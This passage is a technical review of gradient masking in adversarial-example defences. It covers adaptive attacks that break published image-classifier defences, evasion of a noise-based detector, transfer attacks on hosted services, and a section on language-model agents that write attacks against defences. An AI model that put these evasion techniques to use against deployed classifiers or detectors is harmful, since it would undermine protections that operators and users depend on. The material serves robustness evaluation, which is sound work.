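One of the 13 defences uses error-correcting codes. It gives each class a string of zeros and ones, trains separate networks to predict the digits, and picks the class whose string is closest to their predictions. Its developers reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and took the fall as evidence against gradient masking. But ε = 0.5 is large enough to turn every image grey, so a working attack should have reduced accuracy to about 10% or less, and theirs was clearly failing.

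The cause was in the code, which passed each network's raw output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then took a logarithm. For large outputs, the sigmoid rounds to 1 and the gradient vanishes. Tramèr and colleagues removed both steps and used Carlini and Wagner's loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then lowered it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, running each attack five times from different starting points, and keeping any input that fooled the classifier.

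### When the attacker can't skip the faulty part

The k-winners-take-all defence applies its rule throughout the network, so an attacker can't skip it. As the image changes, the loss stays roughly constant for a short distance, then jumps when the set of winning values changes. The gradient describes the loss only on the flat piece around the current point.

Suppose the loss for one pixel is flat except for a jump of 0.1 at every thousandth of the pixel's range. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the average of the gradients at nearby points. But the losses at two points a hundredth of the range apart differ by about 1, which shows which direction increases the loss.

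Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the slope from differences in the loss, much as SPSA does, but over distances comparable to the whole perturbation budget. Their printed formula averages gradients, which would miss the jumps, but their text describes finite differences. They used 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, compared with Square Attack's 5,000 queries in AutoAttack. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for a normally trained network and 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

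### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is often a poor objective for an attack when a defence changes how the network is trained. One defence gives each class a fixed centre among the network's internal features and assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre. The highest raw score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, the usual fix, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the scores and moved the image's features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

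A loss can also be easy to maximise but measure the wrong thing. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class. In one version, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i$, and rejects the image if even that score is low. The developers' own adaptive attack maximised

$$L(x')=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x').$$

Suppose the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. An attack that adds 5 to both raises the loss from 1 to 6, but the classifier still picks the true class. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised

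$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x')$$

until t was ahead, and then raised $h_t$ alone so that the classifier would not reject the image. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Detectors need a different loss again. One of the 13 defences rejects an image if random noise changes its scores in an unusual way. Ordinary PGD produces examples on which the network is abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the label. The detector can notice both. Tramèr and colleagues chose an unmodified image $x_t$ from another class and made the attacked image imitate its raw scores, by minimising

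$$\|s(x')-s(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The detector caught only 17% of these examples, although its developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Averaging over the noise with EOT reduced detection to 0%. The developers had also used EOT, but with the standard loss, and most of their attacks had failed.

The table gives results for several of these defences on CIFAR-10, in percent. The budgets are 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost the same. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it.

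| Defence | Before | After | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1 | 0 | Slopes measured over larger distances |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Slopes measured over larger distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | Under 5 | Sigmoid and logarithm removed |
| Fixed class centres | 24 | Under 0.5 | Loss based on the centres |
| ME-Net | 35 | 15 | EOT added to BPDA |
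| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50 | 32 | EOT added to BPDA |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55 | 37 | One target class at a time |

Adding ME-Net made adversarial training less effective, since the same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so its designer has to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues thought they were close to the true robust accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training because their attack was simple and nothing in the defence seemed likely to mask gradients. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. These are good reasons to stop, but a better attack could still exist.

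### A front end that hides the gradient

Masking is harder to spot in the code when every component has a derivative. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The front end has standard convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds the input back to the output and normally helps gradients pass through. They trained only the front end, using PGD examples for at most one epoch and a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

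The trained front end hardly changes the image, so the classifier keeps its accuracy on clean images and almost all of its adversarial examples. A function can stay close to its input and still have a misleading slope. Suppose a front end replaces a single pixel value x with

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

Suppose a defense replaces each input value x with x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which changes the value by at most 0.01. The slope of this function is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points, so a gradient attack would go the wrong way almost half the time. But the average slope between two points 0.2 apart is always between 0.9 and 1.1, so BPDA, which treats the slope as exactly 1, would work almost perfectly.

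The real front end may not work exactly this way, although Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none. Their results on 500 CIFAR-10 images fit the same pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255 for a single ResNet-18 and for a randomised ensemble, which uses one of three networks, picked at random, for each prediction. The sampling error is at most 6 points at 99% confidence.

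| Attack | One network | One network, front end | Ensemble | Ensemble, front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| PGD, 50 steps, five starts | 0 | 88 | 2 | 89 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not tested | 75 | not tested | 70 (with Square Attack) |
| Square Attack | 1 | 1 | 76 | 74 |
| PGD with finite differences | 3 | 5 | 66 | 64 |
| PGD with BPDA | not tested | 0 | not tested | 3 |

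For a single network with a front end, the full AutoAttack would still have shown that the classifier is not robust, because Square Attack reduces its accuracy to 1%. A comparison of FGSM with PGD would probably have looked normal. PGD accuracy is only 3 points below clean accuracy, so FGSM accuracy could be more than 3 points above PGD accuracy only if FGSM made the classifier more accurate than it is on clean inputs.

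### Randomised ensembles

The ensemble without front ends has the opposite weakness. PGD reduces its accuracy to 2%, but Square Attack reduces it only to 76%. Each query may reach a different network, so the margin can fall because of the choice of network rather than the change to the image. One unusually low value can then make the attack reject useful changes. Front ends block the gradient attacks and random choice blocks Square Attack, so an ensemble with both defenses keeps 70% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that includes both kinds of attack, but BPDA lowers that to 3%.

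Adversarial training made the overestimate larger. Boytsov and colleagues repeated the experiment with classifiers adversarially trained at only 2/255 before the front ends were added. At 8/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD with EOT followed by Square Attack. That is 17 points higher than the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026, although RobustBench would not accept a random classifier. They then computed Auto-PGD examples on the classifiers without front ends and gave them to the complete ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%.

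The software may make this mistake easier. The paper that introduced AutoAttack describes a Square Attack for random classifiers, but according to Boytsov and colleagues, the package's version for them contains only gradient attacks. They add that a user who runs the standard version on a random classifier gets only an easily missed warning. A network can also be random by accident if it is left in training mode.

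AutoAttack does work on some randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built one from three different architectures, each adversarially trained at 8/255 and without a front end. The networks averaged 52% accuracy under PGD when attacked separately. The ensemble kept 64% accuracy under PGD without gradient averaging, since a step that fools one architecture may not help against the next. AutoAttack lowered it to 47%. Averaging gradients works if the individual gradients are useful, and they aren't when the networks have front ends.

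The models with front ends still showed signs of masking. Their accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even with an unlimited budget. PGD with finite differences was also stronger than ordinary PGD against them, whereas it was 9 to 13 points weaker on three adversarially trained networks without front ends.

### The attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence whose original evaluation found only 60% of planted examples, combines random processing with an unusual way of counting votes. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and attaches a small classifier to several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

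1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, return the third-highest score across the layers.

Suppose five layers give a wrong class the scores 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6 after the two subtractions. CrossMax returns the middle score, −2. An attack that raises the −4 to −3 makes progress in one layer, but the output is still −2, so the gradient with respect to that layer's score is zero. By contrast, the average of the five scores would rise by 0.2.

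*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports how accuracy changed as the evaluators built up their attack. They used 100 test images and a budget of 8/255. From the fourth row on, each attack includes the changes in the rows above it. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
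| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a model with averaged scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack. The evaluators think running it for many steps helped, because random errors in the gradient partly cancel out.

For the transfer attack, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, ran PGD on that version, and tested the images on the original defence. These images were much more effective than ones computed on the full defence. They should have been less effective if CrossMax had made the classifier robust, so CrossMax was masking the gradient. An attack on the average pushes all the layers towards the wrong class, and once enough of them have moved, the third-highest score moves too.

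EOT then averaged each gradient over several random versions of the processing. The tuning used more PGD steps (up to 400), more samples for each gradient (up to 100) and Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy. Tuning came last, so its 16-point effect on CIFAR-10 may depend on the earlier changes. More samples, for example, would have helped little while CrossMax was still distorting every gradient.

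A second group of evaluators attacked the defence separately, using Auto-PGD with the same averaged model and 100 EOT samples. They first allowed perturbations of up to 3ε, then reduced the limit to ε, so that the attack could find a good direction early. With 1,000 steps, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. Accuracy was 10.9% when an image counted as correct only if it was classified correctly under both groups' attacks. With 100 images, the standard error at this level is about 3 points, so the two attacks are about equally good.

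The defence's developers had also argued that their model's gradients looked meaningful. Starting from a blank image and maximising the score for "cat" with no limit on the perturbation produced cat-like features, which is typical of robust networks. The model's low accuracy under the adaptive attacks shows that a network can have such gradients without being very robust. ME-Net also had interpretable gradients.

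### Checking the attack itself

The first version of this evaluation contained a serious bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. A pixel with a brightness of 100 could rise to 108 in the first stage and 116 in the second. After k stages, the total perturbation could be as large as k × 8/255. According to the corrected report, the perturbations were ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error.

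A bug like this, which lets an attack exceed its budget, can make a robust classifier look broken. Mistakes usually have the opposite effect, because a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

For the corrected version, the evaluators split the work between two programs. The first runs the attack and saves the resulting images to disk. The second loads those images and evaluates them on the original defence, without using any of the attack's code. An evaluation program like this should compare each saved image with the original test image and confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε or left the valid range. It should also include every component of the defence that the attack removed, and make fresh random choices if the defence uses them. The images should be saved in a lossless format because lossy compression could change their pixels.

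### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. That was reasonable for fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but AI agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, and they have already broken many defences this way.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested agents based on language models on two sets of defences. One set came from a self-study course, whose designers had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. The other was researchers' original code. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The two models did almost equally well on the exercises but not on the real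 defences, so the exercises were a poor guide to performance on real code.

In the preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had the agents work in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. The FGSM stage tests whether the gradient is useful before the agent spends time on a longer attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Most failures came before any attack began, often because the code was hard to convert or used an old software library. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

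Some of the later failures came from gradient masking that the agent had created itself. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable component with one whose gradient was just that of the sum of the pixels. The code ran and the gradient was not zero, but the gradient was unrelated to the classifier's errors. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD failed, the agent never found the right fix.

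The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. This standard is loose enough that Gomes's PGD-trained ResNet-18, with 66% clean accuracy and 27.5% under AutoAttack, would count as broken even though it shows no sign of masking. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack on the benchmark does not definitively show that a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it.

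These figures are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still lists the difference between exercises and real code among the main open problems, but it relies on the preprint's figures. The more recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants could read a defence's code and write attacks suited to it. Developers of image defences can already have an agent attack their code before publication, which cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the preprint's tests.

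## Gradient masking in classifiers built for use

Most of the evidence of gradient masking comes from research defences, which are networks that researchers publish to show that a method resists attacks. Anyone who has such a network's code and weights can compute its gradients. With a hosted commercial service, the company keeps the model and outsiders see only its outputs. A third group consists of ordinary networks that developers have prepared for deployment by compressing them, converting them for special hardware or training them with privacy protection, often without considering attacks.

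Researchers have fooled classifiers on commercial services, but apparently no one has publicly documented gradient masking in a named commercial product. Researchers have found masking in laboratory versions of models prepared for deployment, mostly image classifiers trained on public datasets. These experiments show that common preparation steps can damage gradients, but they don't measure how often this happens in products.

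### Hosted services

Comparing FGSM with PGD requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a hosted service returns only labels or scores. An outsider who receives scores could estimate the gradient with SPSA and use the estimate in both attacks. But the estimate can be useful even where backpropagation gives zero, so a normal gap between these attacks would not rule out masking. This approach would also take 7.7 million queries for 1,000 images with Gomes's settings for SPSA.

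Training a substitute network makes a transfer attack possible with far fewer queries. Papernot and colleagues' method from 2016 works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Copy each image, and move the copy a short distance along the sign of the substitute's gradient for the label that the service gave.
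4. Ask the service to label the copies, add them to the set, and train the substitute again.
5. After a few rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the service.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. The copies are shifted in directions that change the substitute's output quickly, which helps the substitute learn the service's decision boundaries.

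Besides the MetaMind classifier, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries, the error rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. The images were handwritten digits, and the researchers had supplied the training data, so they were testing classifiers that the services had trained for a customer, not a company's ready-made image recogniser. The results are also ten years old and are weak evidence about current services.

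High error rates show that these classifiers were easy to fool, but not that they masked their gradients. To show masking, an evaluator would need the weights to run a white-box attack, and would need to find that it did worse than the transfer attack. The same limit applies to any later attack on a hosted service, however successful. Masking would not protect a service from a transfer attack, because the attacker never uses the service's gradient.

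If the transfer attack fails, the substitute may be a poor match for the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends a substitute whose predictions depend on a small set of sensitive pixels, since related systems are likely to be sensitive to the same ones. Its tests usually include only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, so their success rates can't be converted directly into robust accuracy on a whole test set.

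### Quantised and binarised networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Its effect on the gradient depends on which numbers the developer rounds. If the developer rounds only the weights, they are still constants, and backpropagation gives the correct gradient for the quantised network. Rounding the values that pass between layers makes the gradient less accurate, because backpropagation then needs BPDA, which usually replaces the rounding with the identity function in the backward pass. This approximation is crudest in binarised networks, which reduce these values to −1 or +1.

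*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) describes two suspected kinds of masking in binarized networks. One comes from large raw scores, which in one convolutional network were about four times those of the full-precision version. If the true class in a two-class network leads by 5, its probability is 99.3%. Multiplying the scores by four raises the lead to 20, and the probability then rounds to 1 in single precision. Dividing the scores by a constant fixes this. The other kind comes from jumps in the network's output and is harder to repair.

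*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) checked a binarised ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for gradient masking in several ways. Under PGD with a budget of eight brightness levels, binarised networks were clearly more accurate than full-precision ones, even with 20 random restarts. Changing the budget revealed nothing unusual, but changing the number of steps gave signs of masking. So did a transfer attack, in which PGD examples computed on the full-precision version fooled the binarised network more often than examples computed on the binarised network itself.

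Masking in a quantised network can also come from its training. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) trained a Wide ResNet on FGSM examples. The network's accuracy was 94.18% under FGSM computed on the network itself, but 51.65% under FGSM computed on a VGG-16 network. The paper attributes the difference to FGSM training, not quantisation. A developer who tests such a network only after quantising it could easily attribute the masking to quantisation by mistake.

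### Spiking networks

Spiking networks pass binary pulses between their units over several time steps, which can save energy on specialised hardware. The attack's result depends on the smooth surrogate that replaces the derivative at each unit's firing threshold. Let u be the distance between a unit's internal value and its threshold. One common surrogate is

$$g(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}.$$

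A large α makes g a narrow peak, which is closer to the true jump but passes almost no gradient through units far from their thresholds. With α = 2, g falls from 1 at the threshold to 0.09 at u = 1. With α = 20, it falls from 10 to 0.01.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust α during the attack. Their method, ASSG, sets α separately for each unit and time step, in inverse proportion to the unit's average distance from its threshold, so units that stay closer to the threshold get a narrower peak.

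They tested it on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the same 100-step attack with three ways of computing the gradient. Leaky units lose part of their internal value at each time step, while parallel units process all time steps at once.

| Gradient used by the attack | Leaky units | Parallel units |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate from training | 75.1 | 78.6 |
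| HART, an earlier method for spiking networks | 79.5 | 43.4 |
| ASSG | 88.4 | 98.6 |

For the network with parallel units, the choice of gradient changes the success rate by 55 percentage points. The number of steps also matters, since the loss under ASSG began to level off only at around 1,000 steps, according to the supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026). These experiments did not include a one-step attack.

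*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) attacks each image using several surrogate gradients of different shapes and widths, and counts an error if any of them succeeds. It tested a published defence called SNN-RAT, which had a reported accuracy of 21.16% under seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Varying the surrogate lowered this to 13.47%. With the same range of surrogates, accuracy was 32.80% under FGSM and 9.45% under 40-step PGD. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, gave no sign of masking, since accuracy was higher than under either of these attacks, at 46.3% after 5,000 queries.

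The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy would not have revealed the faulty surrogate. For a network trained by the same method, Jiang and colleagues used one surrogate and report 45.0% accuracy under FGSM and 23.0% under seven-step PGD, a gap of 22 points. The 2023 evaluation used varied surrogates and found a gap of 19 points, although both accuracies were about 10 points lower. The two evaluations may have used different trained copies of the network, but a poor surrogate can weaken both attacks by similar amounts.

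A better gradient can matter more than extra steps. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) attacked a TinyImageNet network at 4/255. Accuracy was 15.7% under ten-step PGD with one approximation designed for spiking networks, 14.7% under FGSM with varied surrogates, and 9.2% under ten-step PGD with varied surrogates. An evaluator should therefore use the same set of surrogates for both attacks. Otherwise, the gap between their results will partly reflect the difference between surrogates.

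The same paper shows how to compare a network before and after conversion. The researchers removed 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained VGG-16, converted it to a spiking network, and trained it further on adversarial examples. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, at 8/255.

| Attack | Before conversion | Spiking version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| FGSM | 42.5 | 41.1 |
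| PGD, ten steps | 22.2 | 26.1 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 32.7 | 36.3 |

The gap between FGSM and PGD falls from 20.3 points to 15.0, which alone could mean either better robustness or a worse gradient. Square Attack is a fairer comparison because it runs the same way on both networks. It also does slightly worse on the spiking version, so the conversion and extra training may have made the network slightly more robust, although a stronger surrogate could remove the advantage under PGD.

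Some undefended spiking networks also look robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that undefended SEW-ResNets do about as well as several published defences, and suggests that sparse gradients explain this. The paper checks the gradients' length to rule out masking. But a gradient of normal length can still point the wrong way, and the zeros may come from the surrogate gradient rather than the network's real response to changes in the image. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) describes this risk, and its method of attacking with several surrogates would test the SEW-ResNet result better.

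### Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds noise with a standard deviation of σC, so raising C also increases the noise. The trained network classifies deterministically, so any masking comes from its weights.

Boenisch and colleagues tested this on two small networks for handwritten digits. They ran PGD with a budget of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack's success rate generally rose to 100% with more steps. But on one architecture, with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, it stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. An earlier study had taken results like this as evidence that private training improves robustness. The same settings caused no such plateau on the other architecture, a version of the standard LeNet.

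The researchers then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's output labels, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows gradients to find a small perturbation. The table gives results for the architecture with the plateau. Distances are Euclidean, and larger distances suggest a more robust network.

| Training | Distance for 100% success, Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack success at distance 1 (%) |
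|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3 |
| σ = 2, C = 5 | 1.34 | 95.3 |
| σ = 2, C = 7, fewer epochs | 1.82 | 82.7 |

The last two networks were more robust than the ordinary one when measured by the gradient-based attack, but much easier to fool when measured by Boundary Attack. Most of their gradient entries were zero and the rest were extremely large, which fits gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had no limit on the perturbation, still reached 100% success on both networks, so its success rate gave no sign of masking.

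Boundary Attack's results don't prove that PGD missed adversarial examples within its own budget, because a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 can change a single pixel by more than 0.3. Transfer attacks give better evidence that it did. Boenisch and colleagues computed PGD examples at 0.3 on other networks, and the networks with the plateau were among the easiest to fool with these examples. Boenisch and colleagues did not report FGSM results, so the gap between FGSM and PGD on these networks is unknown.

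### Malware classifiers

A malware classifier decides whether a program is harmful, often from a list of features extracted from the file. Some features are counts, such as the number of sections in the file, and others are shares, such as the fraction of bytes that have each value. Changing every feature by ε, as FGSM does, could produce values that no real file can have, such as 4.3 sections or byte shares that don't add up to 1. The attacker also has to keep the program working.

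A more realistic budget is a list of allowed edits and a limit on their number. Suppose each feature records whether a program imports a certain function, and the attacker may add up to k unused imports but remove none. The attacks then become:

- **One-step:** compute the gradient once and add the k missing imports with the largest positive slopes.
- **Iterated:** add the import with the largest slope, recompute the gradient, and repeat until k imports have been added.

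For a two-class linear classifier, both attacks choose the same imports and the gap is zero, as it is for images. For a more complex classifier, the attacks can choose different imports. Suppose k = 2 and imports A, B and C have slopes of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0. The one-step attack adds A and B, which raises the loss by only 3.2 because the classifier treats them as near-duplicates. The iterated attack adds A first, which lowers B's slope to 0.2, so it then adds C, and the loss rises by 4.0 in total.

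A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but an import is either present or absent, so the prediction can be badly wrong. The evaluator should therefore also run a gradient-free search, which tries allowed edits and keeps those that make the classifier less certain that the program is harmful. For the final count, the evaluator has to build each modified file, confirm that it still works, and extract its features again. Only the gradient-free search applies directly to classifiers with no useful gradient, such as decision trees.

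Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, tested a defence on EMBER, a public dataset with 2,381 features per program. The defence rounds features more coarsely when the classifier is uncertain. The attacks included FGSM, 20 steps of PGD, and a version of PGD that respects the format of Windows programs. The researchers report success rates of 31% to 37%.

To rule out masking, the researchers treated the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass and ran adaptive attacks. But they suggest that the defence did especially well against Carlini and Wagner's attack because the rounding caused "gradient disruption". If so, that part of the improvement probably comes from masking. All the attacks they list use gradients, so a gradient-free search would be the obvious next test. The paper describes the system as suitable for production, but the evidence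 comes from a research prototype, and the speed tests used features extracted in advance.

### Testing the system that users reach

An operator with full access can run the comparison that outsiders can't, but has to run it on the right system. As *Fluently Lying* points out, developers quantise, prune or compile models for small devices, and researchers have rarely checked whether these models still fail in the same way afterwards. Testing the network as it was at the end of training can therefore miss masking that a later step introduced. A suitable procedure is:

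1. Build a copy of the served model that allows backpropagation, and check that its scores match the served model's on unchanged inputs.
2. Run FGSM and PGD on the copy, with all preprocessing included.
3. Send the results through the served system and count only the errors it makes.
4. Do the same with adversarial examples computed on the original full-precision network.
5. Run a gradient-free attack directly on the served system.

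The original network is a good substitute because it usually makes nearly the same predictions as the served one. If adversarial examples made on the original fool the served system more often than those made on the copy, the attack on the copy is missing errors. The transfer attack revealed masking in the binarised ResNet-18 in this way.

The perturbation budget should apply to the file a user submits. Suppose a service shrinks photographs by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. Independent random changes of ±ε mostly cancel within each block, leaving a typical change of ε/4. An attack that backpropagates through the averaging moves all 16 pixels in the same direction and keeps the full ε. Image files normally store whole brightness levels, so the evaluator should round the adversarial image before the final count.

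Numerical precision can weaken an attack in two ways, the first of which is through the loss. In a two-class network, the true class's probability rounds to 1 when its logit leads the other by about 8.3 in 16-bit half precision, compared with about 17 in single precision. The rounding errors that Yu analysed therefore affect more images in half precision.

Precision also limits how small PGD's steps can be. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, or about one brightness level. If the attack stores its image in this format, a step of 0.25/255 is lost to rounding and a pixel in that range never changes. The evaluator should keep the image and the gradient calculation in single precision, and use the precision in which the classifier is served for the final count. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi similarly list half precision for predictions and single precision for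 gradients.

The operator should measure the outcome that matters in use, which may differ from what the attack optimises. *Fluently Lying* used PGD to lower a spiking object detector's total confidence. Ten steps removed only 29% of the detections, but average precision, which measures whether the detections are correct, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A hundred steps of Auto-PGD removed 89% of the detections but left average precision slightly higher, at 0.056. The longer attack looks weaker by average precision, although it was better at lowering confidence. An operator who monitored only the number of detections would have missed most of the damage from the ten-step attack.
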